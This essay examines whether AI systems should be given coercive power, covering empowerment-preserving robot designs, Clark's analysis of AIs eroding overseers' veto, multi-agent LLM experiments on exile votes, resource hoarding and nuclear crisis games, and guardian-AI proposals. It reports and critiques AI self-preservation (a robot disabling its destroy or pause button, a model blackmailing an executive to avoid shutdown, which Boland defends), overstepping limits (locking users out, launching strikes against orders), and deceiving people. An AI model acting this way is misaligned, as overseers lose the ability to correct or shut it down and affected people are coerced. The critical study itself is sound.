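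The protection fails with three people. If each has two options, the sum starts at 3 × ½ = 1.5. If the robot takes away one person's last choice and gives the other two five options each, the sum falls to 1 + ⅕ + ⅕ = 1.4, and the robot prefers the lower sum. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), a later version that derives similar formulas from axioms, gives the general condition. A person's last choice is safe from trades with *k* others, who also start with two options, only if *k* is at most 2^ξ − 1. For a million people, ξ would have to be about 20, and the robot would then care about almost nobody except the person with the least power. So this is another way of weighing some people against others, with a strong preference for the weak, and it falls well short of a side constraint.

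Finally, the robot adds up *U* over time, multiplying the value at each later moment by another factor of γ, which was 0.99 in the simulation. It maximises this total "softly", usually taking the best action but sometimes taking others. If one action scores −1 and another −2, it picks the better one about 97% of the time under the simulation's settings. Heitzig and Potham want the robot to act this way because their measure surely misses some aspects of power, and a robot that maximised it strictly might sacrifice them.

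### One locked door and several toy cases

One simulation had a robot and a human on a small grid. A locked door stood between the human and a green square, and the human couldn't open it. The robot wasn't given the human's goal of reaching the square and treated every open cell as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step aside so the human could get through.

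That is a good result for a robot that never guessed what anyone wanted. But the grid had only one person on it, and she was never in danger, so the robot never had to choose between keeping someone safe and leaving her free.

Heitzig and Potham study harder cases only by analysing small models or reasoning informally. In one model, where a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time, the robot asks her to confirm twice before obeying (once in the 2026 version). In another, the robot has a pause button and a destroy button. It usually leaves the pause button working, because being able to stop the robot is a form of power, but it usually disables the destroy button, because pressing it would permanently end the robot's help. If the robot estimates that its help is valuable enough, it may disable the pause button too. It might also give people false beliefs about one another when the truth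 would make them less able to reach their goals.

Heitzig and Potham think it isn't clear that these effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase total human power by the robot's measure. That reasoning is hard to accept when the system has police powers. The robot resists destruction because it could then no longer protect people's options, just as an AI minimising deaths would resist being switched off because it could then no longer save lives.

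### The climb

A simplified example shows the main problem. Suppose the mountaineer has eight futures to choose from and can reliably bring about any of them, which gives her log₂ 8 = 3 bits. One is a climb on a new route with a 10% risk of death. An AI built to preserve her later options can ban the climb or allow it.

If the AI bans the climb, she keeps seven of her eight possible futures, or log₂ 7 = 2.81 bits. If it allows the climb and she goes, there is a 90% chance that she returns with all eight futures, or 3 bits, and a 10% chance that she dies and has none. Her average is then 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 bits, which is lower, so the AI bans the climb. It overrules a competent adult for her own good, even though its only goal is to protect her ability to choose.

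Even if the AI also counts her present options, it still favors the ban when it looks at least two periods beyond today. Allowing the climb adds 0.19 bits today but subtracts 0.11 bits in every later period.

With eight futures, the AI bans the climb only if the risk is above 6.4%, so it would let her climb the route that kills one climber in fifty. But real people have far more than eight futures, and the problem gets worse as the number grows, because each option counts for less and a smaller risk is enough for the AI to ban one. If she has 1,024 futures, or 10 bits, banning one removes only 0.0014 bits, so the AI would ban a climb with a risk of about 1 in 7,000.

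With the settings in Heitzig and Potham's simulation, the robot accepts even less risk, because it is averse to leaving anyone with little power. If a dead woman counts as having 0 bits of power, and the robot considers only her later power, it prefers to ban the climb once the risk passes about 1.8%, even with only eight futures. It would then close the one-in-fifty route as well.

Their robot may let the mountaineer climb because it doesn't know she wants to. If it treats all eight futures as equally likely, it puts her chance of dying at 10%/8 = 1.25% and leaves the route open. So it would block the climb only for people it thought likely to attempt it. Heitzig and Potham expect it to treat dangerous equipment similarly, handing it over only if it believed the person would most probably not come to harm. They also suggest that designers could let the robot gradually learn people's actual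 goals. That would make it more helpful in many ways but would give the mountaineer good reason to hide her plans, because the robot would close the route if it learned them.

A designer could tell the AI to ignore any options that a person gives up voluntarily, so that it would let a climber climb. But a feverish patient who pulls out his drip is also giving up options, and the AI would have to decide whether he is doing so voluntarily. Feinberg raises this question in his account of soft paternalism, and the AI can't answer it by counting the futures open to the patient.

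### Unwanted futures and dangerous neighbours

Heitzig and Potham count every goal equally, so the climb she has trained for since childhood counts no more than an evening watching television. The result also depends on how the designer divides up the futures. If an evening at home counts as one future, she has eight. If each of a hundred television channels counts separately, she has 107, and losing the mountain makes little difference to the total.

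An obvious fix is to give some futures more weight. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning the weights from human feedback. If the feedback came from the mountaineer herself, the climb could be counted as worth its risk. If the weights were averaged over the population, it probably wouldn't be, since most people don't want to climb mountains. Either way, somebody has to judge how much each part of her life is worth, and Heitzig and Potham left out people's actual goals partly because they are so hard to know.

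The results are worse when people threaten each other. In the case of the man who has threatened to kill his former partner, suppose he is poor and isolated and has only two options, while she has a hundred. The AI can keep them apart by confining him, which leaves him with one option, or by forcing her to move away, which leaves her with fifty. With ξ = 1, confining him adds 1 − 1/2 = 0.5 to the sum the AI minimizes, while forcing her to move adds 1/50 − 1/100 = 0.01, so the AI forces her to move.

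The formula has no term for who is threatening whom, so it has nothing like the liability condition on defensive force. Heitzig and Potham expect their robot to be very reluctant to give anyone the means to harm others. But they acknowledge in the 2026 paper that they have not investigated people's ability to influence one another's power, which is a large gap for a system meant to protect people from each other.

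### Who keeps the veto

The destroy button is one case of a more general problem. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, treats people's ability to override an AI as a cost to almost any goal it might have. In simplified form:

expected achievement = *X*\* − *vL*

Here *X*\* is how much of its goal the AI would achieve if nobody overrode it, *v* is the probability that somebody does, and *L* is the average loss when that happens. If *X*\* is 100, *v* is 5% and *L* is 40, the AI would achieve 98 on average. Halving the chance of an override raises that to 99, whether the goal is making paperclips or curing malaria.

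A goal of human welfare gives the AI a strong reason not to get rid of people, because it would have nobody left to benefit. Clark mainly argues that this goal gives the AI much less reason to leave its overseers' veto alone. The AI could make itself indispensable or influence the overseers until they never use a power they still formally have. Even harming them would barely reduce total welfare, because there are so few of them. If ten people oversee an AI that serves ten million, and everyone fares equally well, reducing the overseers' welfare to nothing lowers the total by only a millionth. The result is a subtle form of paternalism, in which people are well cared for but can no longer choose a different caretaker.

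The argument applies only to an AI that sees no benefit in being overridden. An AI that expects its overseers to catch its mistakes has a reason to keep their veto, as in the off-switch game. Clark also concedes that the incentive may be too small to act on, particularly when the AI behaves well and people rarely want to override it.

A goal of preserving choice should do better than a goal of welfare in one respect. Clark thinks the gap can close if everyone under the AI's rule loses something when it captures the overseers, and being able to replace the AI could be among the goals that the robot counts for each resident. Capturing ten people would then take an option from all ten million. But each of them would lose only one option among thousands, and the robot would weigh that loss against all the help it expects to give. When it made that calculation for the destroy button, it usually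 disabled the button. Clark's other way to close the gap is to treat autonomy as a side constraint, which forbids capturing even one overseer, however much good would follow. That seems the safer choice for the veto, even in an AI that weighs everything else.

### Beyond small grids

All of these methods require the AI to predict what people could still do, and the number of possibilities grows very fast. Exact relative reachability compares every pair of states. A world described by just 20 yes-or-no facts has about a million states, and so about a trillion pairs. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using a sample of representative states instead.

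Attainable utility preservation takes less computation, because the agent only has to learn how well it could do on each auxiliary goal. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports that the method scales to complex environments. This is encouraging for avoiding side effects, but the method still preserves the agent's options rather than people's.

Heitzig and Potham's robot has more to learn because it needs a model of the world and of how each person would pursue various goals, whether or not the person has them. Their 2025 paper describes how neural networks could approximate the formulas, but they are unsure whether the second stage of training, in which the robot learns its own policy, would settle on a stable answer. The simulation used simple lookup tables. The 2026 paper is purely theoretical and leaves larger tests to later work.

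Heitzig and Potham also acknowledge the danger of wishful thinking. A robot that scores well when people have many options could come to rely on a model in which people have more options than they do. It might calculate that a woman can easily leave her house because its map shows a back door that someone bricked up years ago. They call for independent attempts to break the whole approach, and for tests with real people in large, safety-critical settings.

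## How do current AI models act when given power over others?

Heitzig and Potham designed their robot to protect people's options, but the AI systems in wide use today are large language models, which contain no formula for the value of freedom. Researchers therefore have to run experiments to learn how these models use power. Most experiments so far put a model in charge of a simulated fishery, team or country, where it can hurt only other AI agents.

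### Voting to remove a member

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let groups of models write their own coercive laws. In the simulation, GovSim-SelfGovern, five agents share a fishery for up to 12 rounds. Each agent needs seven fish a round and starves if it can't cover a shortfall from its savings. The fish left in the lake double in number before the next round, up to the lake's capacity.

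After fishing, the agents discuss what to do and propose laws, which they write as short computer programs. A checker tests each law on a copy of the simulation and shows the voters what the law would do. If a majority approves, the law takes effect and stays in force. Laws can cap catches, fine agents, redistribute savings or remove an agent from the group.

Rehm ran each arrangement five times with each of eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Mistral Large 3. In the easiest version, the lake could supply 50 fish a round and the agents needed 35. Groups with laws lasted all 12 rounds without starvation in 75% of runs, versus 52.5% for groups that could not make them. This difference is not statistically significant after Rehm corrects for the number of comparisons.

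In the version Rehm calls fatal, the lake's capacity falls until it can supply only 28 fish a round, enough for four agents but not five. The group then has to live off savings or shrink.

| Arrangement under fatal scarcity | Runs that lasted 12 rounds without starvation, out of 40 | Average number of survivors |
|---|---|---|
| No laws | 0 | 0.45 |
| Majority vote | 1 | 0.45 |
| Majority vote, with extended reasoning | 11 | 0.82 |
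| One agent enacts laws alone | 6 | 0.47 |
| Majority vote, with a stocked treasury | 11 | 1.40 |

A run counts as a success here if nobody starved, even if the group removed some of its members. Like a goal of minimising deaths, this measure ignores coercion. In the only successful run under an ordinary majority vote, the agents passed a law that removed four of the five agents, including the one that wrote it.

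The agents often proposed laws that would remove an agent but rarely passed them. Across all versions of the lake, 17% of the 2,171 proposals would have removed an agent whom the checker named to the voters. Only 1.6% of these passed, compared with 35% of the laws that capped catches. Many of the removal proposals were also far harsher than necessary. Under fatal scarcity, 91 of 118 would have removed at least two agents at once, although a full lake could still feed four.

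Extended reasoning and a treasury already holding 100 units each led to 11 successes. With extended reasoning, the agents proposed and passed more removals, and every success depended on them. With the treasury, they hardly proposed removing anyone, and ten of the successful groups kept all five members. In this game, giving the agents another way to feed everyone did more to prevent coercion than having them think longer.

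When one agent could enact laws alone, every removal law took effect, but only six runs succeeded. These agents also passed fewer laws than the majorities did, so the result doesn't show whether concentrating power was itself the problem.

### What changes the vote

The agents' votes on removal depended heavily on the note they were given, which suggests that they did not vote against removals out of an objection to exiling anyone. Rehm collected 5,760 ballots on a single removal law, varying the circumstances and a short note that went with it. Without a note, agents under fatal scarcity accepted their own removal 34% of the time. A note about their duty to the community raised this to 91%, and a note telling them to act in their own interest lowered it to 2.5%.

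The duty note made agents much more willing to leave but barely more willing to remove someone else. Another note required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning before any removal. It cut approval for removing another agent by 28 percentage points, compared with only 10 for a note stating that the removed agent would die. This suggests that the models give legal procedure some weight, but it is a poor result for anyone relying on their aversion to harm. Under every note, agents reported an ethical concern on more than 90% of ballots, so many voted for removals they had just described as ethically troubling.

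Timing mattered even more than procedure. In a second experiment, with 2,382 usable ballots, agents approved a removal 8.3% of the time when it would happen at once and the checker identified the victim. Approval rose to 54.7% when the same law would remove someone only in a later round, so the checker showed no victim. Most of the agents understood what they were voting for, since about two-thirds of those who read a summary of the delayed law mentioned the removal when they explained their votes.

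This isn't necessarily a fault, because people also tend to prefer general laws passed before anyone knows whom they will affect. But it means a group of models might approve a general power to confine people that the same models would refuse to use on a particular person. Anyone reviewing AI-drafted laws should ask whom they would affect in some realistic cases.

Rehm's results come from one kind of resource and groups of five, and each set of ballots used a single law. The agents also had a personal stake, since they could be voting on their own removal. An AI that governs people would not usually be subject to its own laws.

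### Bosses and kings

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) studied what happens when one agent has more power than the rest. In its simulation, SovSim, four copies of a model share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. Whatever they leave doubles, up to a maximum of $120, but the pool collapses if less than $12 remains. In the equal version, all four choose at the same time, and each may take up to $30. A "boss" chooses last, after seeing what the others took, but has the same limit. A "king" also chooses last and may take everything that is left. In the final version, the king also tells the others how much is in the pool and may lie about it.

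Borah tested eleven models, with five runs of each version. The share of runs that lasted all 12 rounds was 34.5% lower with a boss than in the equal version, 72.7% lower with a king, and 87.3% lower with a king who could lie.

GPT-5's groups did much better when there was a limit on what the powerful agent could take. They survived in all five runs with a boss but in none with a king, where the pool lasted fewer than four rounds on average. GPT-4o's groups survived under a king every time, while GPT-4o-mini's kings took 96% of what was left and the pool collapsed in the first round.

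Poor arithmetic doesn't explain the collapses. When Borah tested that skill separately, GPT-4o-mini chose a sustainable amount every time. All six models tested also recognised, in at least 92% of questions, that restraint would yield more over several rounds.

Even the kings that showed restraint may not have done so for reassuring reasons. In the surviving runs that Borah illustrates, the kings of GPT-4o and o3 took little until the last round, when the pool no longer had to recover, and then took a large share. That is sensible play in a game with a known end, and an AI official that knew when it would be replaced would be in a similar position.

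SovSim is better evidence about greed than about paternalism, because Borah's kings had no duty to look after anyone and the scoring rewarded agents for what they took. The other agents couldn't talk to the king, punish it or vote it out. Borah also used settings that make a model answer in nearly the same way each time, so the five runs are weaker evidence than five independent trials would be.

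### A coordinator nobody knows about

In both the fisheries and the kingdoms, the agents could identify who had power. *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (Fukui, 2026) compared groups with a visible leader, groups with a hidden coordinator and groups of equals. The other agents received the hidden coordinator's summaries as anonymous updates to team policy. Each group had five agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and half of the groups received long ethical instructions.

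In the 150 confirmatory runs, the agents lived in a building whose automated management made increasingly abusive demands and eventually ordered them to choose one person to send out into the freezing cold. Fukui reports that agents with a hidden coordinator showed less protective behaviour and that the coordinator became "dissociated".

Both findings are weaker than they sound. "Protective behaviour" is a count of certain words, which doesn't show whether any agent protected anyone. Among groups with the ethical instructions, Fukui's figures work out at about 28 such words per agent with a hidden coordinator, 30 with a visible leader and 31 among equals.

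The main evidence for dissociation is that hidden coordinators devoted 44% of their actions to private monologue, compared with 22% for visible leaders. But the hidden coordinators were instructed that the others could not directly see their statements, which gave them a strong reason to say little in public. Fukui's dissociation score also rises with the number of protective words, which another measure counts as good behaviour. Fukui registered the hypotheses after collecting the data on the abusive building, but before analysing those data.

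In a separate task, teams organised in the same three ways reviewed a software design with three planted errors. All 125 teams found at least one, so an inspector who checked only whether they found errors could not have told which teams had a hidden coordinator.

### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026), a professor at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival superpowers, each with nuclear weapons to defend its country. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

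On every turn, both leaders assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to full nuclear war. With its game against itself counted twice, each model played a side 14 times. Payne's percentages correspond to these totals:

| Highest level reached, at least | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
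|---|---|---|---|
| Use of tactical nuclear weapons | 12 of 14 | 11 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Threat of a strategic nuclear strike | 9 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 5 of 14 |
| Full nuclear war | 0 of 14 | 1 of 14 | 2 of 14 |

News coverage emphasized a figure of 95%, but sources define it differently. In Payne's paper, it is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as putting their forces on alert. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* uses it for scenarios with nuclear threats, and Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* uses it for the 20 of 21 games in which someone used a tactical weapon.

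The bottom row of the table is misleading too. To simulate the confusion of war, Payne's program occasionally replaced a leader's choice with a more aggressive one. According to Payne's main text, GPT-5.2 never chose full nuclear war. It chose a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in another, and the program raised both to full war. Some of the paper's footnotes still describe full war as GPT-5.2's choice. *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on LessWrong, objects that Payne's totals count these accidents as the model's behaviour. The criticism is fair, but GPT-5.2 still doesn't look peaceful, because it chose the expanded nuclear campaign itself.

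Deadlines seemed to make GPT-5.2 much more likely to use tactical nuclear weapons. It used them in one of the six games it played without a deadline and in all eight it played with one. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed. Still, testing the model only without a deadline would have made it look much safer than it was with one.

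No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing. After a nuclear move, the opponent backed down only 25% of the time. The game itself may partly explain this pattern, because every contest had a winner and the models played leaders under severe pressure.

Other simulations have produced less alarming results. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises an earlier study by Rivera and colleagues, in which all five models tested tended to escalate, but violent or nuclear actions were rare. In a crisis game described in War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, two nuclear-armed states avoided war both before and after one of them received new tactical nuclear weapons. The players set their own agendas in both rounds, so the goals a designer assigns may matter a good deal.

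### Launching in English, holding back in Japanese

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) reduced the crisis to one decision. The model advises Alpha, which has nuclear weapons, in a contest with Beta, which has none. Alpha can launch and win immediately with no risk of retaliation, or choose something milder. The instructions mention winning but not civilians. Touchent tested nine models in four languages, running each combination of model, language and situation 30 times.

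Even when Alpha was about to win, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English, but never in Japanese. GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 launched nearly every time in every language. Claude Opus 4.6 never launched in English when Alpha was level or ahead, but launched in 90% of runs when Alpha was losing.

Touchent then kept the prompt in English and told Sonnet which language to reason in. Sonnet launched in 93% of runs when told to do all its analysis in English and 37% when told to do it in Japanese. The rate had been 40% with no such instruction, so the instruction to analyse in English itself had a large effect.

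Sonnet launched less often when it used moral language. In the English runs where Alpha was winning, it launched once in the 13 runs with moral words and 11 times in the other 17. Rehm's agents, whose ballots asked about ethics, reported ethical concerns on almost every ballot but often approved the removal anyway. Moral reasons that a model raises unprompted may better predict what it will do, although Touchent can't show that they cause the restraint.

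### From games to real authority

When Touchent asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, several models refused to answer. Touchent then presented the launch as a move in a board game, and all nine models took part. The launch rates therefore show how the models play a game, and the models might act differently if they believed that people would die. This is only partly reassuring, because a government could describe a real strike in the same abstract terms, and the model would have little other information.

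*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that such abstract scenarios offer limited insight into how real conflicts escalate. They also leave out most of the checks on real authority. A suspect can appeal against a detention order, for example, and an officer can refuse to carry it out. Payne's leaders and Borah's kings faced no court that could overrule them and no officer who could refuse their orders. Rehm's agents did need a majority vote for removals, and that requirement stopped nearly all of them.

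None of these studies directly tests how a model weighs a person's liberty against her safety. No agent had to decide whether to let the feverish patient leave the hospital or whether to close the mountaineer's route. Rehm's note about due process comes closest, but it concerned the removal of an AI agent from a fishery. None of these percentages is a reliable estimate of how often an AI police force would coerce people.

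The models' sensitivity to wording is harder to dismiss. If one sentence can move their votes by almost 90 percentage points, whoever writes the instructions for an AI police force has great control over its behaviour, perhaps without realising it. Testing the force under one set of instructions would not show how it would behave under another.

### Intervening without being asked

Anthropic's May 2025 system card, or safety report, for its model Claude Opus 4 describes tests that look more like ordinary work. In these tests, the model found evidence that its users were doing something seriously wrong. When it had access to a command line and instructions to take initiative, it often locked the users out of computer systems or emailed the press and law enforcement.

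Locking someone out is coercion on Anderson's account, because it disables the person directly. Contacting the police leaves the coercion to someone else, which is one loophole in a rule that only forbids an AI from using force itself. Anthropic warned that such interventions could misfire if the model had incomplete or misleading information. For example, a fraudster could plant false evidence against an honest accountant so that the AI locks her out of the company's records. Forethought ranks prosocial drives below a rule against breaking the law, but this ranking would not clearly prevent such mistakes, since reporting an apparent crime is usually legal.

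Models also exceed or resist their orders in other ways. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes simulations by Xu and colleagues (2025) in which some of twelve models disobeyed a supervisor's commands and launched nuclear strikes. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

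*Moral Responsibility or Obedience* (Boland, 2025) takes a much more favourable view of disobedience. One of its examples is an Anthropic experiment in which Claude controlled a fictional company's email and had the goal of promoting American industrial competitiveness. Claude discovered that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair, and it threatened to reveal the affair. Its reasoning listed the harm that a shutdown would do to its mission and to American interests. Boland considers this an early form of ethical reasoning and thinks that safety tests wrongly treat obedience as a substitute for ethics. He points to the Nuremberg trials, which rejected the idea that following orders excuses a crime.

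Boland is right that people should want an AI to disobey some orders, and that tests should include cases where disobeying is right. But the blackmail is a poor example, because an AI with almost any goal could make a similar argument against being switched off. The Nuremberg principle is also about refusing to take part in a wrong, which doesn't require threatening anyone. An AI ordered to confine an innocent man could refuse to lock the door and tell a judge why, while still letting its operators switch it off.

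## Could a guardian AI with a narrow mandate keep the peace?

A guardian AI is tasked with preventing catastrophes and has the power to coerce people to do so. Its supporters hope that giving it only a few duties would limit how often it uses that power. If it only has to prevent wars and engineered plagues, it has no reason to close the mountaineer's route, as it would if it had to protect people from every harm. But even a few duties may require a great deal of surveillance and force, and more duties may be added later.

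### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The usual case for a guardian AI starts from the danger of new technology. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which do some harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons were grey because they need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. If a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough, a great many people could have destroyed a city.

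The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

1. States cannot watch and stop people reliably enough to prevent every serious crime.
2. No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
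3. People and states have varied motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in global GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Changing people's motives would not help much. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city if it were easy, and that no punishment would deter them. In a population of 8 billion, that is at least 8,000 people, and persuading half of them to give up would still leave at least 4,000. He therefore concentrates on the other two features, whose remedies are preventive policing and global governance.

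Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what the policing might look like. Everyone wears a "freedom tag", fitted with cameras and microphones, around their neck. Software interprets the recordings as they come in, and when it finds something suspicious, an officer looks at the footage and can send the police or a drone. Bostrom also mentions locking up anyone who seems to have more than a 1% chance of attempting mass murder. He expects that after attacks on a few great cities, the public would support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, which would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners if there were 8,000 plotters.

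*Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that surveillance is neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent catastrophe. Cheap vaccines or good masks could also stop an engineered virus, and a state that watches everyone could stay rich and powerful without stopping pandemics. A commenter replied that a "black ball" is a technology that devastates civilisation by default, so the argument already assumes that masks and vaccines have failed. The commenter is right about the definition, but the argument then depends on whether such a technology is possible, which nobody knows.

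The commenter also complained that critics treat Bostrom's analysis as a recommendation. Bostrom told the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell that his paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". He says general protection against black balls would require it, and he counts this as one reason in its favour among others for and against. He also warns of "turnkey totalitarianism", in which a surveillance system built for emergencies is ready for any later government that wants to oppress people.

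In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković would rather map possible technologies in advance, so that people can identify the black balls and avoid them. He also worries that oppression creates would-be destroyers. Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. A novel is not evidence of how common this reaction is, but even a rare reaction could matter. If worldwide surveillance turned one person in ten million into a plotter, it would create about 800 plotters.

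Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, criticise the shift in security from countering threats to managing risks. A threat is direct and imminent, while a risk is only a condition that might lead to harm later, so security measures against risks can spread almost without limit. They also fear that a powerful group could pass off its own interests as those of humanity. Both worries apply to a guardian AI, because someone has to specify which risks it guards against and whose safety it protects.

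### The AI Nanny

Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, proposed giving this sort of job to a machine. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, wanted to delay the Singularity, a runaway burst of technological change, until people had worked out what kind they wanted. His AI Nanny would be about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance and control a huge force of robots, with connections to self-driving cars, robot factories and the automation systems in people's homes. Its goals would include:

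- a strong inhibition against changing its goals, or rapidly changing its own intelligence;
- a mandate to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years;
- a mandate to help abolish disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of basic goods;
- a mandate to prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to carry out its other goals;
- a strong inhibition against actions with results that a strong majority of humans would oppose, if they knew about them in advance;
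- a mandate to stay open to suggestions from thoughtful humans that it has misread its goals.

A mandate to abolish involuntary death is not narrow, because it gives the AI a reason to concern itself with the mountaineer again, and with what everyone eats.

The majority rule is the main protection against coercion, and it protects minorities badly. If a strong majority means two-thirds, the AI could lock up a million people who know how to engineer a virus unless about 5.3 billion people would object, and frightened people might well approve. The rule also concerns what people would think if they knew, so the AI only has to predict their response and never has to tell them or hold a vote.

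Goertzel chose the word "nanny" because a nanny leaves when the children have grown up. But his AI nanny would hand control to another AI, and nothing on the list returns control to people. If nobody has solved the hard problems after 200 years, he suggests launching the nanny again for another couple of centuries. He answers only "Oops" to the objection that someone might find a fatal flaw just after the launch, when nobody could undo it.

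### Five premises

Goertzel's argument starts from the premise that nobody can feasibly halt the exponential advance of technology. Bostrom agrees about technology in general, since halting it would mean stopping inventive activity nearly everywhere. But he thinks people can hold back particular lines of work, such as using lasers to enrich uranium. The premise therefore supports the case for a guardian less than it seems to, because a guardian is only necessary for dangerous technologies that people cannot hold back this way.

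The next premise is that individuals and groups will be able to do more and more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources. This is plausible for biology, but nuclear weapons are a counterexample so far. Bostrom notes that 73 years after Hiroshima only nine states had them, and no non-state group is believed to have had one. The cost of defense also matters. In the comments, *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* gives the example of a virus that costs $5 per infection, which a vaccine at $1 per dose might defeat.

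Goertzel also assumes that humans will become less and less able to monitor technology and prevent disasters. This fits poorly with his argument that the AI Nanny could watch the whole world because surveillance technology is advancing very fast. Bostrom likewise sees a strong trend towards states being able to monitor their citizens, at least in the physical world. Goertzel could reply that governments will collect far more footage than they can understand. That is a good reason to have an AI analyse the footage, but a much weaker reason to give it control of the robots.

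The fourth premise is that an AI Nanny is significantly easier to build than a technology that would reliably bring about a good Singularity. Even if it is easier, it may still be far too hard. Goertzel expected advanced AI to have explicit goals that its designers could write down, and he conceded that the job might be much harder with a system whose workings they barely understood. Today's large language models are much closer to that kind of system. He also dismissed the argument that AI systems tend to seek power, because he thought it applied only to systems competing with rough equals. But an AI without rivals can still have instrumental reasons to keep control, as the AI that minimises deaths did.

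Finally, Goertzel holds that a permanent or very long constraint on new technology is undesirable. Most people would probably share this value judgement. It also counts against his own design, because the term is two hundred years, or about eight generations, and he is willing to renew it.

Together, the premises make a reasonable case for better monitoring and for slowing a few technologies. They do not show that the AI Nanny would be less dangerous than the disasters it is meant to prevent, even though Goertzel says this is the comparison that matters.

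### An AI police force without superintelligence

Alexey Turchin rejects the fourth premise in *Narrow AI Nanny*, a manuscript from about 2018. He argues that a superintelligent nanny brings back every problem of controlling a superintelligence. He proposes using narrow AI instead, systems that are very good at particular tasks such as breaking codes, finding patterns in huge databases or steering swarms of drones. Humans would run these systems as a worldwide "AI Police", which would look for unauthorised AI research as well as nuclear and biological dangers.

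Someone would first have to gain the power to install this police force everywhere. Turchin's plan has four steps:

1. Gain a decisive advantage over every other country, and know that you have it.
2. Use it to take over the world.
3. Set up global surveillance of every possible source of catastrophe.
4. Ban advanced AI research, or let it advance slowly along some safe path.

Turchin thinks this would most likely begin in an intelligence agency of a nuclear superpower, and that the advantage might last no more than a year. He does not recommend the plan and calls it possibly immoral. The second step could start a world war if the superpower overestimated its advantage, and could lead to a corrupt global dictatorship even if it succeeded. He would much prefer a United Nations committee for preventing global risks, though he thinks even that would need an AI police force.

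In this version, only the AI's capabilities are narrow. The mandate covers every possible source of global risk, and people do the coercing, so the danger lies in the goals of whoever commands the AI rather than in the AI's own goals. Turchin also assumed that narrow AI would advance while general AI lagged behind, which general-purpose language models have since undermined.

### The night watchman

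A more recent proposal, *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, limits the mandate. It takes its name from the night-watchman state, an idea popularised by Nozick. Such a state protects people from violence and theft, keeps its monopoly on force and does little else. An artificial superintelligence (ASI) would do the same among countries. According to the post, Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple were thinking about a very similar idea, under essentially the same name, in 2022. A commenter also sees a resemblance to the "Security Services" in an earlier report by Drexler.

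The proposal is meant for a situation in which the United States and China are racing to build superintelligence, war looks possible, and researchers have learned how to make AI systems they can trust. The two countries would agree to build a night watchman AI together, write down its duties, and inspect its training so that neither could hide a back door in it.

The guardian AI's central duty is to prevent large-scale aggression and catastrophes, such as invasions, genocide and bioterrorism. It would leave individual murders to national police, so it would not go to the house of a man who has threatened his former partner. If it saw Russia preparing to invade Poland, it would warn Russia that the invasion would fail. If Russia went ahead, it would destroy Russia's weapons without injuring anyone.

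Both the warning and the destruction of the weapons are coercive, but they are about as defensible as coercion can be, because the warning comes first, the attack is imminent, the force is directed at the attacker, and it does less harm than the invasion would. It is doubtful that the AI could destroy the weapons "without injuring anyone", since tanks and submarines have people inside. A superintelligence might disable a submarine's missiles and leave its engines running, but the author gives no method, and an AI forbidden to risk a sailor's life might have to let some attacks go ahead.

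Other duties are harder to defend. The night watchman would stop other people from training comparably powerful AI systems, or audit those systems to make sure they would not do anything it would try to prevent. Someone who trains a large AI model is not attacking anyone, so this duty is pre-emptive. To avoid holding everyone else back forever, the night watchman would keep improving itself and raise the limit on what it considers safe.

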